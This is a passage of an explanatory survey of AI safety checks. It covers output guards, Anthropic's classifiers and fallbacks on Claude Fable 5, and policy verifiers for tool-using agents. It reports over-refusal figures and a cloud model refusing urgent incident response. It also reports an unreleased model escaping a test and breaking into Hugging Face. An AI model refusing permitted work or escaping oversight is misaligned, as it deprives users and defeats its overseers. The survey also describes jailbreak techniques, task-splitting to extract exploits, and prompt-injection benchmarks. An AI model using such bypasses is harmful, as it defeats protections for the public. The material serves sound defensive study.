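|---|---|---|---|
| LoD, judging requests | 0.3% | 62.5% | 88.4% |
| LoD, retrained to judge answers | 9.5% | 11.2% | 70.8% |
| ProGuard, reading finished answers | 18.7% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 58.4% |

Retraining LoD removed most of its false rejections but made it miss many more harmful answers. The trade-off was much better with Qwen, where false rejections fell from 63.9% to 13.0% and misses rose only from zero to 0.3%. Part of the improvement may come from training on data similar to the test data, which the original LoD lacked. ProGuard was not retrained this way, and its poor results show that seeing a finished answer isn't enough to make a guard accurate.

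The second column also overstates what users lose when a guard judges requests. Li and Zhan count a blocked harmful request as a false rejection if the generator would have refused it, even though the user gets a refusal either way.

The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, to which Li and Zhan added generated pictures. OutGuard still blocked 58.4% of them with LLaVA and 63.2% with Qwen. The retrained LoD blocked all of them with Qwen. Most of the harmless training examples were ordinary questions about pictures, while the harmful requests came from collections of attacks, so the guards may have learned to react to alarming topics. Lenin and colleagues found a similar problem in HaloGuard, whose verdicts at first depended mostly on the request.

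Li and Zhan left both generators unchanged, so their experiments don't show whether either could safely refuse less. OutGuard's advantage depends partly on the generator refusing many of the harmful requests that OutGuard lets through. If developers trained the generator to comply more often, more of those requests would lead to harmful answers, which OutGuard would have to catch.

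## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model behind two sets of checks

OpenAI's two image modes used different generators, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the checks. Anthropic made a cleaner comparison possible on 9 June 2026, when it launched one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and ran behind classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for *distillation* (training another model on Claude's outputs). Claude Mythos 5 was for vetted users, with some of those classifiers lifted. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model, so any difference in what they do for a user comes from the checks.

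Since April, Anthropic had limited an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyberdefenders and providers of critical software because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Members of this programme, Project Glasswing, now received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity checks. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the cybersecurity checks but drop the biology and chemistry ones.

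The classifiers belong to the same family as those that can stop Claude in mid-answer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they activate when a user asks for a potentially harmful task or when the model produces potentially harmful output. A request on a sensitive subject can therefore trigger them even if Fable's answer would have been harmless. Li and Zhan measured this weakness in guards that judge requests.

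### Handing over to a weaker model

When a classifier fires, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers in place of Fable rather than the request being refused, and the user sees a notice. The checks are meant to prevent *uplift*, meaning help with serious harm that a malicious person could not have got elsewhere. Opus 4.8 was already on sale, so an attacker who receives its answer gains little. A harmless user who sets off the classifier by mistake still gets an answer from a good model.

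Suppose an answer from Fable is worth 10 points to a user, an answer from Opus 8 and a refusal nothing. The user loses 10 points if a false rejection ends in a refusal, but only 2 if it ends in a handover to Opus. With handovers instead of refusals, Anthropic could make five times as many false rejections for the same total loss, which makes a wide safety margin easier to justify.

How much a user loses in a handover to Opus depends on the task. Opus may answer a simple question about passwords just as well. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, and on a long, difficult job the user may lose what they paid extra for. Opus models also have their own cybersecurity checks, so a handover can still end in a refusal.

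The best measurement of this loss of performance comes from the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The developer and blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the cybersecurity checks caused this five-point drop on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Fable therefore completed about 8% fewer tasks than the same model without the checks, even with Opus as a fallback. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the checks intervened.

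A fallback also has to be safe. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, Opus. Anthropic reasons that this is tolerable because anyone can attack Opus directly. It would no longer be tolerable if Anthropic made the fallback much more capable without strengthening its checks.

### A margin set wide on purpose

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how likely they are to do harm. Some are clearly harmless, such as ordinary programming, and others are clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Ambiguous requests fall in between because they could help either an attacker or a defender. The policy for Fable 5 was to block both the ambiguous and the harmful requests. The safety margin extends the blocking to requests that are probably harmless,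 and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

The margin catches some harmful requests that look innocent, and it also blocks weak jailbreaks. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0 to 100, with harmful ones normally scoring above 60, and a wording trick might lower any score by 10 points. If the threshold is 60, a harmful request that would have scored 65 now scores 55 and gets through, but a threshold of 30 still blocks it. At the lower threshold, the only extra requests the trick lets through are those that would have scored between 30 and 40, and nearly all of them are harmless.

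In biology, the margin at first covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples of how hard it is to separate good uses from bad. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Building a classifier that could tell such work from weapons research would have delayed Fable by weeks or months, so Anthropic decided to block almost all biology and release the model for other uses.

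The wide margin therefore allowed an earlier release but made the model less useful to biologists. This conservatism differs from that of robot shields, which block actions because their sensors are uncertain. Anthropic expected more work to improve the classifier but chose not to wait for it.

### Under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic reported that the checks triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, Fable 5 performed essentially like Mythos 5. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the figure counts every fallback, including correct ones, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted. Some readers mistook the figure for the false-positive rate.

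The 5% is also a rate per session, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and the classifiers flagged each one independently with a probability of 0.25%, about 4.9% of sessions would include a fallback. Comparing the 5% with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's earlier system refused on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore misleading.

The average also hides large differences between users. CovertSwarm, a security-testing firm, objected in *Claude Fable 5* that for anyone doing security work, "that 5% is the job". If security staff accounted for 3% of sessions and the checks interrupted all of them, along with 2% of everyone else's, the overall rate would still be just under 5%.

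Early reports from security staff largely matched that description. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said that Fable rejected anything even loosely connected to cybersecurity, including requests to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that asking it to "write secure code" set off the checks. SC Media reported both complaints. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US said that legitimate prompts triggered the fallback much more often than the 5% figure suggested, and that terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a known software flaw, were enough to trigger it.

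Anthropic had already called the checks stricter than ideal in its launch announcement and promised to reduce false positives. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined the company, described the checks as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also had a restriction that took effect without notice to the user. Anthropic worried that the model would help other developers build powerful AI faster, without matching safeguards. When the system detected work on frontier language models, such as building the software that trains them, it made Fable's answers worse instead of handing over to Opus. The system card, a document of safety disclosures, listed the possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or adding a small set of retrained weights.

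Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the reaction within hours of the launch. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the covert limits "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, which would increase the imbalance of power.

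Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, judged the hidden checks differently from the visible ones. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that the cybersecurity and biology checks were consistent and within Anthropic's rights, though frustrating. But he said he could no longer trust the model in his own field, and he asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier there too.

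Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had apologized and said that it would visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give a reason to developers using the model through its programming interface. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the check at first. People can probe a visible check, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden check can be narrower and produce very few false positives, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

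The technical argument for hiding rejections is sound, because a user who sees each one can reword the request until a version passes, just as a generator that keeps retrying finds the mistakes in a list of tests. But hiding them also does more harm to each harmless user the checks catch. A programmer who sees a handover can rephrase the request or switch to another company's model, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it and may start to doubt good answers too. That doubt affects everyone who works in the field, so the figure of 0.03% of traffic understates the harm.

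Making the limits visible settled only part of the dispute. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals, and Howard's objection about power applies equally to visible limits.

### The suspension in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

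The suspension was related to the checks. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the checks. Anthropic later reported that researchers at Amazon had used a prompting technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also links the export controls to this technique.

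Anthropic argued that the bypass had done no harm. It tested less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its view, the technique had unlocked only requests within the safety margin, the routine defensive work that Fable blocks as a precaution. The company said that if recalling a model over a narrow bypass became the standard, nearly all new releases would halt.

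This account comes from a company with a strong interest in the outcome, and the government has not published its own analysis. Still, the argument points to a drawback of wide margins. The more harmless requests a developer blocks, the more ways there are to "break" the checks without gaining anything dangerous. It is therefore hard to judge how serious a reported bypass is until someone establishes what it unlocked.

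Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first, if Anthropic's tests are right.

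About 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it deprived defenders of a tool while GLM-5.2, a Chinese company's model, took its place (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly rejected routine coding and debugging requests more often.

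Some users concluded that Fable had become less intelligent during its absence. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group took a day to find that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8 and that Fable itself had not changed.

### Fewer interruptions in biology and cybersecurity

The first large reduction in fallbacks came on 7 August. Anthropic had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should notice the biggest change, and doctors and nurses can get more help with clinical tasks. By then, biology fallbacks also went to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so the remaining ones should be less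 disruptive.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Most of these rejections result from a policy that forbids dual-use work, not from classifier errors, so a more accurate classifier would still block that work.

Fable 5.1 brought the next reduction on 1 September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% drop in cybersecurity false positives. Elsewhere, the announcement describes the reduction as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. These are different quantities, because an intervention can be correct and so not a false positive.

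Part of the drop also came from a change of policy. The new policy allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, but not to write exploits for them. Under the old policy, the classifier was correct to reject requests to find such flaws. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

The evidence of improved accuracy is better for work that was always meant to be allowed, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to incidents. In a sample of real traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5.

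By November the arrangement was the same, except that vetted users had wider access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model in two forms, with strong cybersecurity and biology checks on Fable. Mowshowitz (2026) also finds in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the safeguards are the only difference between them.

### Why a stronger model called for more caution

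Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. Its classifiers fired less often than Fable 5's had at launch but more often than Opus 5's.

The v × m calculation shows why, once it includes the amount of harm, h, that each missed violation does:

expected harm = v × m × h.

If a new model makes a successful attack twice as damaging and the same share of users attempt one, m has to fall by half to keep the expected harm constant. Developers can lower m with a better classifier. Until they have one, they can lower the existing classifier's threshold, which also blocks more harmless requests.

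Anthropic's tests, run without the checks, show where the added danger lay:

| | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model found a flaw in open-source software | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Open-source targets on which it gained the highest level of control | 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Trials in which it wrote a working exploit for a test version of the Firefox browser | 98.0% | 88.4% | 52.4% |

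The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 was far better than Opus 5 at exploiting them. This fits the new policy. Opus 5 already helped the public look for flaws in source code, so letting Fable do it too added little risk. But exploits from Fable would give an attacker something new.

Anthropic also kept blocking searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies distribute software. These searches favour attackers, because defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect and attackers often don't. Anthropic allows tasks that favour defenders and blocks those that favour attackers, which also blocks some honest users.

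### The model without its classifiers

Without the classifiers or any added instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless but sensitive requests in Anthropic's tests, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. It gave a safe response to 94.7% of harmful requests, down from 96.9% for Fable 5. When Anthropic added the standing instructions the model receives on the company's public website, safe responses rose to 99.5%, and refusals of harmless requests rose to 0.34%.

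One would expect this if a developer relaxed the generator and relied more on other layers, but the results don't establish that Anthropic did so deliberately. Most of the difference from Opus 5, which scored 96.3%, came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline these requests and then give detailed advice on reducing harm. The cybersecurity and biology classifiers would not catch most of those answers.

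### Vetting the user

Even a perfect classifier can't always tell a defender from an attacker by text alone, because both may send the same request. Under Wan and colleagues' bound, a classifier that blocks 99% of such requests from criminals must also block at least 99% of identical requests from a hospital's security team. Vetting the hospital's staff provides evidence missing from the text.

Anthropic runs two schemes of this kind, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Each relaxes the checks in its own field and leaves the others in place. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still open only to a set of US organisations. The cyber programme offered only Opus and Sonnet models, and Mythos was due to follow. By November, both programmes had expanded, and organisations in either field could apply for Mythos.

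Business customers can also use the unrestricted model, Mythos 5.1, indirectly through Claude Security, though they can't direct it freely. The product uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews.

Some defenders think vetting doesn't fully solve the problem. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post from the security group Cisco Talos, describes an incident in July in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run itself, but lost time during the attack by switching. Bianco doesn't name the model that refused, so the case is evidence about strict checks in general rather than about Fable.

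Bianco adds that attackers face no such penalty, since they can choose a model that doesn't refuse, and that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead Fable is. If attackers can do the same work with an unrestricted model, blocking Fable inconveniences only defenders. The case for the checks is much better if Mythos-level exploits are not available elsewhere, because the checks then withhold something of value. Vetting can also help in an emergency, but only if the defender got access beforehand.

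### Misuse that gets through

The published reductions are all in how often the system blocks or hands over. That rate can fall because the classifier makes fewer false rejections or because it misses more misuse, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Anthropic has not published the share of real misuse that gets past Fable's checks (m in the calculation).

Its tests give indirect evidence. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful cybersecurity examples, but that doesn't show how they handle attacks unlike those in the collection. Even for similar attacks, a classifier that caught all of 1,000 examples could still have a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 calls to the model to complete a task such as encrypting a victim's files, and could go back and try again whenever the system blocked it. Fable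 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5, which suggests that reducing false positives had not made it much easier to break.

Outside testers had little success either. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to make 100 harmful and 100 dual-use requests for information, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use requests. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for the original Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

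Measuring m in live traffic would be much harder. If one session in 100,000 were an attempt at serious misuse and the checks missed 5% of these, only one session in two million would contain misuse that got through. Reviewers would have to find those sessions among all the ones that looked harmless, and they would need a better test of harmfulness than the classifier.

Some misuse may not violate the policy in any single exchange. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws. In ten sessions, its testers split the job into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never revealed the target or the purpose. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only by using a less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have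 done as well without Fable.

A classifier that reads only one conversation can't detect a plan spread over several conversations and two companies' models. Anthropic initially required all traffic on Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, partly to find attacks that extend across many requests. Business customers objected to the loss of privacy. Under a replacement policy that Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, they will keep the data on their own cloud systems and, by default, do any human review themselves.

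## Agents whose actions are checked against company rules

The classifiers around Fable look for content that could help someone do serious harm. A company whose AI agent books flights or pays refunds faces a more ordinary problem. The customer is usually honest, but the agent can break a company rule while helping them, for example by cancelling a ticket that the customer had no right to cancel. The agent acts through *tools*, programs that look up or change records. Checking only the agent's final message would be too late to stop a refund or a file deletion, so the verifier has to examine each call before the tool runs.

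Developers usually put the company's policy in the agent's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how well this works on τ²-bench, a standard test in which simulated customers talk to an agent that works for an airline, a shop or a phone company. In the airline conversations, the open model Gemma 4 26B made 353 changes to the records, and 234 of them (66%) broke at least one rule. Many of these violations were second changes made after the customer had said yes only once. The share of changes that broke a rule falls to 37% if one yes may cover several announced changes.

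### One cancellation rule and three answers

Under the airline's policy, a customer may cancel a booking within 24 hours of making it, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, a customer with an economy ticket may cancel only if they bought travel insurance and meet its conditions. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation first. For an economy ticket, this becomes a test on four facts:

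allow if confirmed AND (booked within 24 hours OR cancelled by the airline OR covered by insurance).

| Customer confirmed | Booked within 24 hours | Airline cancelled | Insurance covers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Not looked up | Allow |
| Yes | No | No | Not looked up | Undecided |
| Yes | No | No | No | Deny |
| No | Yes | No | Not looked up | Deny until the customer confirms |

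Nobody has looked up the insurance in three of these cases. It could change the answer only in the undecided one, so the right response there is to look it up.

When a fact is missing, a verifier that can only allow or deny a call must still do one or the other, and the form of the rule may settle which. Yu and colleagues' system, also called NOMOS, uses two kinds of rule. A precondition blocks a call until something is true, and a prohibition blocks it while something is true. If nobody has checked the insurance, "cancel only if insured" blocks the call, while "do not cancel if uninsured" lets it through. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

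### ToolGuard: rules compiled into code

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system that translates a company's policy into code that checks the agent's actions. This happens before the agent goes into service. A language model assigns each rule to the tools it governs and writes examples of requests that follow or break the rule. The system turns these examples into tests. A model then writes the checking code and revises it until the code passes every test or the model runs out of attempts.

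When the agent calls a tool, this fixed code runs first. It can use the details of the call, the conversation and read-only lookups, so it can check the insurance directly. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise its plan. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a ready-made version for developers who build agents with Langflow.

Translating the policy into code loses some of it. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that Zwerdling and colleagues had assigned to the tools by hand. They also wrote 61 tests for the six airline tools that change data. GPT-4.1's code passed an average of 82% of these tests when the model worked from the manual assignment and 75% when it worked from the automatic one. The code failed more often on permitted actions than on forbidden ones, which the researchers attribute to invented code that kept some checks from finishing.

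On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, ToolGuard raised success on a single attempt from 45% to 69%, and the share of tasks solved in all ten attempts from 23% to 50%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action and asking it to reconsider raised the second figure only to 27%. But a verifier that blocked every change would also do well on these tasks, so they don't measure how much permitted work ToolGuard prevents.

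Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) also tested this in *PolicyGuard*. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, 24 call for a refusal and 26 for a permitted change. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, ToolGuard raised the number of refusal tasks solved in all four attempts from 23 to 24, but cut the number of permitted-change tasks from 13 to 5. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, refusals rose from 18 to 19 and permitted changes fell from 6 to 3. Only GPT 5.4 solved more tasks overall with ToolGuard. ToolGuard's safety in this test therefore came largely from agents taking fewer actions.

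One reason may be that the guards could not check whether a customer had confirmed. Kang and colleagues report that the code they tested did not receive the conversation, although Zwerdling and colleagues list it among a guard's inputs. Guards that used the conversation might block less. When Kang and colleagues ran their own verifier, a language model, without the conversation, it approved no changes in 104 runs of the permitted tasks.

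### Fewer actions or better ones

Like ToolGuard, NOMOS uses a language model only to prepare the rules, and each decision then takes microseconds. Yu and colleagues counted the changes that Gemma carried out with and without NOMOS, and judged them by a separate set of hand-written rules.

| | Changes carried out | Broke a rule | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no checks | 353 | 234 | 119 |
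| Airline, NOMOS | 116 | 3 | 113 |
| Shop, no checks | 611 | 188 | 423 |
| Shop, NOMOS | 582 | 40 | 542 |

At the shop, the agent made almost as many changes as before, and many more of them complied. Most of the blocks there were for missing confirmations, which the agent could then ask for. At the airline, the agent mainly made fewer changes. The number of compliant changes there hardly fell under the strict reading of confirmation, but it fell by about half, from 223 to 113, if one yes may cover several changes.

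Task success rose from 39% to 48% at the airline and stayed about the same at the shop. The airline score is weak evidence of better work, because 24 of the 50 tasks call for a refusal and an agent that never changed anything could score up to about 48%. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, NOMOS cut the number of changes from 413 to 28 over 250 conversations, and success rose from 23% to 47%.

A strict policy can also prevent most useful work. Yu and colleagues wrote security rules for AgentDojo, a test in which text is planted in files or messages to hijack the agent. The rules mostly limited the agent to people, channels and addresses that the user had named or, for payments, had paid before. In the banking tasks, successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 79% to 71%. In tasks on Slack, a workplace messaging service, successful attacks fell from 70.5%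 to zero, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90% to 14%. Many ordinary Slack tasks require the agent to act on names it finds in what it reads, and the attacks rely on the same behavior.

### VeriGuard: checking code with a proof

ToolGuard relies on tests to check its code. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof that covers every possible input. A language model turns a written security request into checking code and a *contract*, which states what must be true before and after the code runs. For the cancellation rule, the contract might state that the code returns "allow" only if the customer has confirmed.

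The system first looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and revises the code until the code passes them. Finally, Nagini, a program that proves properties of Python code, tries to show that the code always fulfils the contract. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code again.

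Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through planted instructions, corrupted memories and hidden triggers. Without a defence, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. VeriGuard stopped them all. So did a language model that judged the same information directly, but agents completed fewer tasks with that judge:

| Agent model | Tasks completed, no defence | Language model as judge | VeriGuard |
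|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 40% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 45% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 68% | 85% |

VeriGuard's agents finished more of the users' tasks than agents behind an equally safe judge, so they weren't safe just because they did less. The attack rate reached zero before Miculicich and colleagues added the formal proof, so this benchmark can't measure how much the proof contributes.

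On a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no errors with any of three models. On a test of rules for web browsing, the GPT-4o version caught 99% of forbidden actions, but the rules permitted about 9% of the actions it blocked.

The proof also leaves two gaps. A language model writes the contract, so a person has to check that it matches the request. At runtime, another model extracts the facts from the agent's records. If that model wrongly reports that the customer is insured, the proven code will apply the rule correctly but to false information.

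### PolicyGuide: directions at every turn

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) directs the agent before each reply to the customer, whereas a verifier that waits for the agent to attempt a change finds skipped steps late. GPT 5.4 first turns the whole policy into a map of steps and branches, with a condition for when each step is complete. The map for the airline's policy has 158 points. For every open request, a verifier model finds the current position on the map, moves forward to the first incomplete step, and prompts the agent to take it.

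Suppose a customer asks for a seat from New York to Los Angeles and the agent tries to book it at once. PolicyGuide has the agent ask for the customer's ID, look up the profile, collect the trip details and search for the flight. The agent then settles payment, baggage and insurance, and asks the customer to confirm a summary. The verifier authorises the booking only after these steps. The customer's word is enough to establish a choice or consent, but a fact such as insurance cover counts only if a tool has returned it. When the verifier can't yet decide whether a rule is met, PolicyGuide therefore tells the agent to look up the missing information.

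With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 46% to 62% at the airline, from 60% to 61% at the shop and from 19% to 61% at the phone company. Kang and colleagues attribute the large gain at the phone company to its policy, in which about 54% of the requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with about 4% or 5% in the other two policies. Success at the phone company rose from 44% to 72% on tasks that call for a refusal and from 4% to 55% on tasks that call for a change, so the agent became safer by taking better actions rather than just by refusing more often.

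PolicyGuide also helped when customers lied to get forbidden changes. In a test with 20 such airline tasks, 20% of attempts succeeded against the unguided agent and 8.7% against PolicyGuide.

### Does guidance restore what blocking costs?

PolicyGuard, the earlier system from the same researchers, falls between ToolGuard and PolicyGuide. Its verifier reads the whole conversation but acts only when the agent attempts a change. If it blocks the change, it names the missing step or the next question to ask. The table shows the share of airline tasks that each agent solved in all four attempts.

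| Agent and type of task | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, refusals | 75% | 88% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT 5.4, permitted changes | 19% | 19% | 19% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refusals | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, permitted changes | 50% | 19% | 58% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, refusals | 75% | 79% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, permitted changes | 23% | 12% | 23% | 46% |

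For GPT 5.4, these figures don't show the full extent to which ToolGuard's blocking reduced success. On single attempts, the agent completed 43% of permitted changes with no guard, 21% with ToolGuard, 44% with PolicyGuard and 59% with PolicyGuide. Success was thus about the same as with no guard when the agent got advice after a rejection, and higher when it got directions earlier.

Advice is not the only difference, though. ToolGuard also explains its rejections, and PolicyGuard probably makes fewer false ones because it can read the conversation. VeriGuard's tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash isolate the effect better, because only the response to a violation changed:

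| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 45% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 12% | 62% |
| Stop the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63% |

Asking for a new plan added about 19 points to task success, and stopping the call kept the attacks out.

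The quality of the advice also matters. When Kang and colleagues kept PolicyGuide's verifier but gave it the policy text instead of the map, GPT 5.4 solved 19% of the permitted airline changes in all four attempts, the same as with no guard. When they gave the agent the map and removed the verifier, it solved 15%. With the verifier and the map together, it solved 35%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so PolicyGuide's overall leads over ToolGuard and PolicyGuard on them could be due to chance. Its 41-point lead over PolicyGuard on the phone company tasks is much too large to be due to chance.

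PolicyGuide's verifier runs about 7 to 11 times per conversation and costs between $0.34 and $0.56. Conversations take more than five times as long with it.

### A generator that may only propose

PolicyGuide also depends on a cooperative agent, because it intercepts the first unauthorised change after each customer message but lets an immediate retry through. When Kang and colleagues forced such retries in 13 saved conversations, all 13 succeeded.

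Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, assume instead that the generator may be hostile. Their example is a *driver*, the program through which an operating system controls a device such as a disk. A language model could write a new driver for each machine to suit its hardware and workload. But a compromised supplier or poisoned training data could make the model put a harmful command where no test would find it, and nobody can undo a write that has destroyed data.

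Proving each driver correct would be one defence. However, every new version would need a new proof, and the proof would hold only if its model of the hardware was complete, the compiler was reliable and the machine ran exactly the code that the proof covered. Hu and colleagues instead give the driver no access to the device. A fixed monitor, which they call a *mediator*, carries out every command itself. A disk write would take five steps:

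1. The operating system asks the mediator to write eight blocks of data, starting at block 100, from a given area of memory.
2. The driver asks which places in the device's queue are free. The mediator answers and issues a token that the driver can't forge.
3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token.
4. The mediator compares the command with the original request and checks that the chosen place in the queue is free. It uses up the token whether or not it accepts.
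5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command and records the result, which must be one of three that the specification lists.

Suppose the driver proposes block 200 instead. Ordinary memory protection would allow this, because the address is valid and the data come from the right area of memory. The mediator still has the original request, which was for block 100, so it rejects the command. Retrying doesn't increase the risk, as it would with an unreliable checker, because the comparison is exact. The driver can still plan, but in this example it chooses only the place in the queue.

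Hu and colleagues have not built the mediator, so there are no measurements of its overhead or the errors it stops. They leave open how large it would be, how much delay it would add by handling commands one at a time, and how often a proposal would go out of date before the mediator checked it. Even a perfect mediator would not make a driver useful, since a hostile driver could propose nothing or always pick the slowest permitted option.

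The approach works only if the mediator can determine from each command which operation it belongs to, and has access to every fact the specification uses. A disk command such as "write these blocks" meets both conditions. A mediator that watched individual blocks could not enforce rules about files, because creating, renaming or deleting a folder might change the same block. The mediator must also control every route to the device, be able to group commands into operations, have a complete list of possible results, and require an explicit command to make data survive a crash.

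An airline agent's call to cancel a booking clearly names the operation. But the customer's consent appears only in the conversation, so that part of the rule can't be checked with an exact comparison like the one for block numbers.

### Rules that change in translation

All these systems depend on turning written rules into the right tests. Yu and colleagues examined the candidate rules that Gemma extracted from the policies and found that 37% of the 79 airline rules and 13% of the 53 shop rules could not work as written. For example, the shop requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. Gemma's version blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started.

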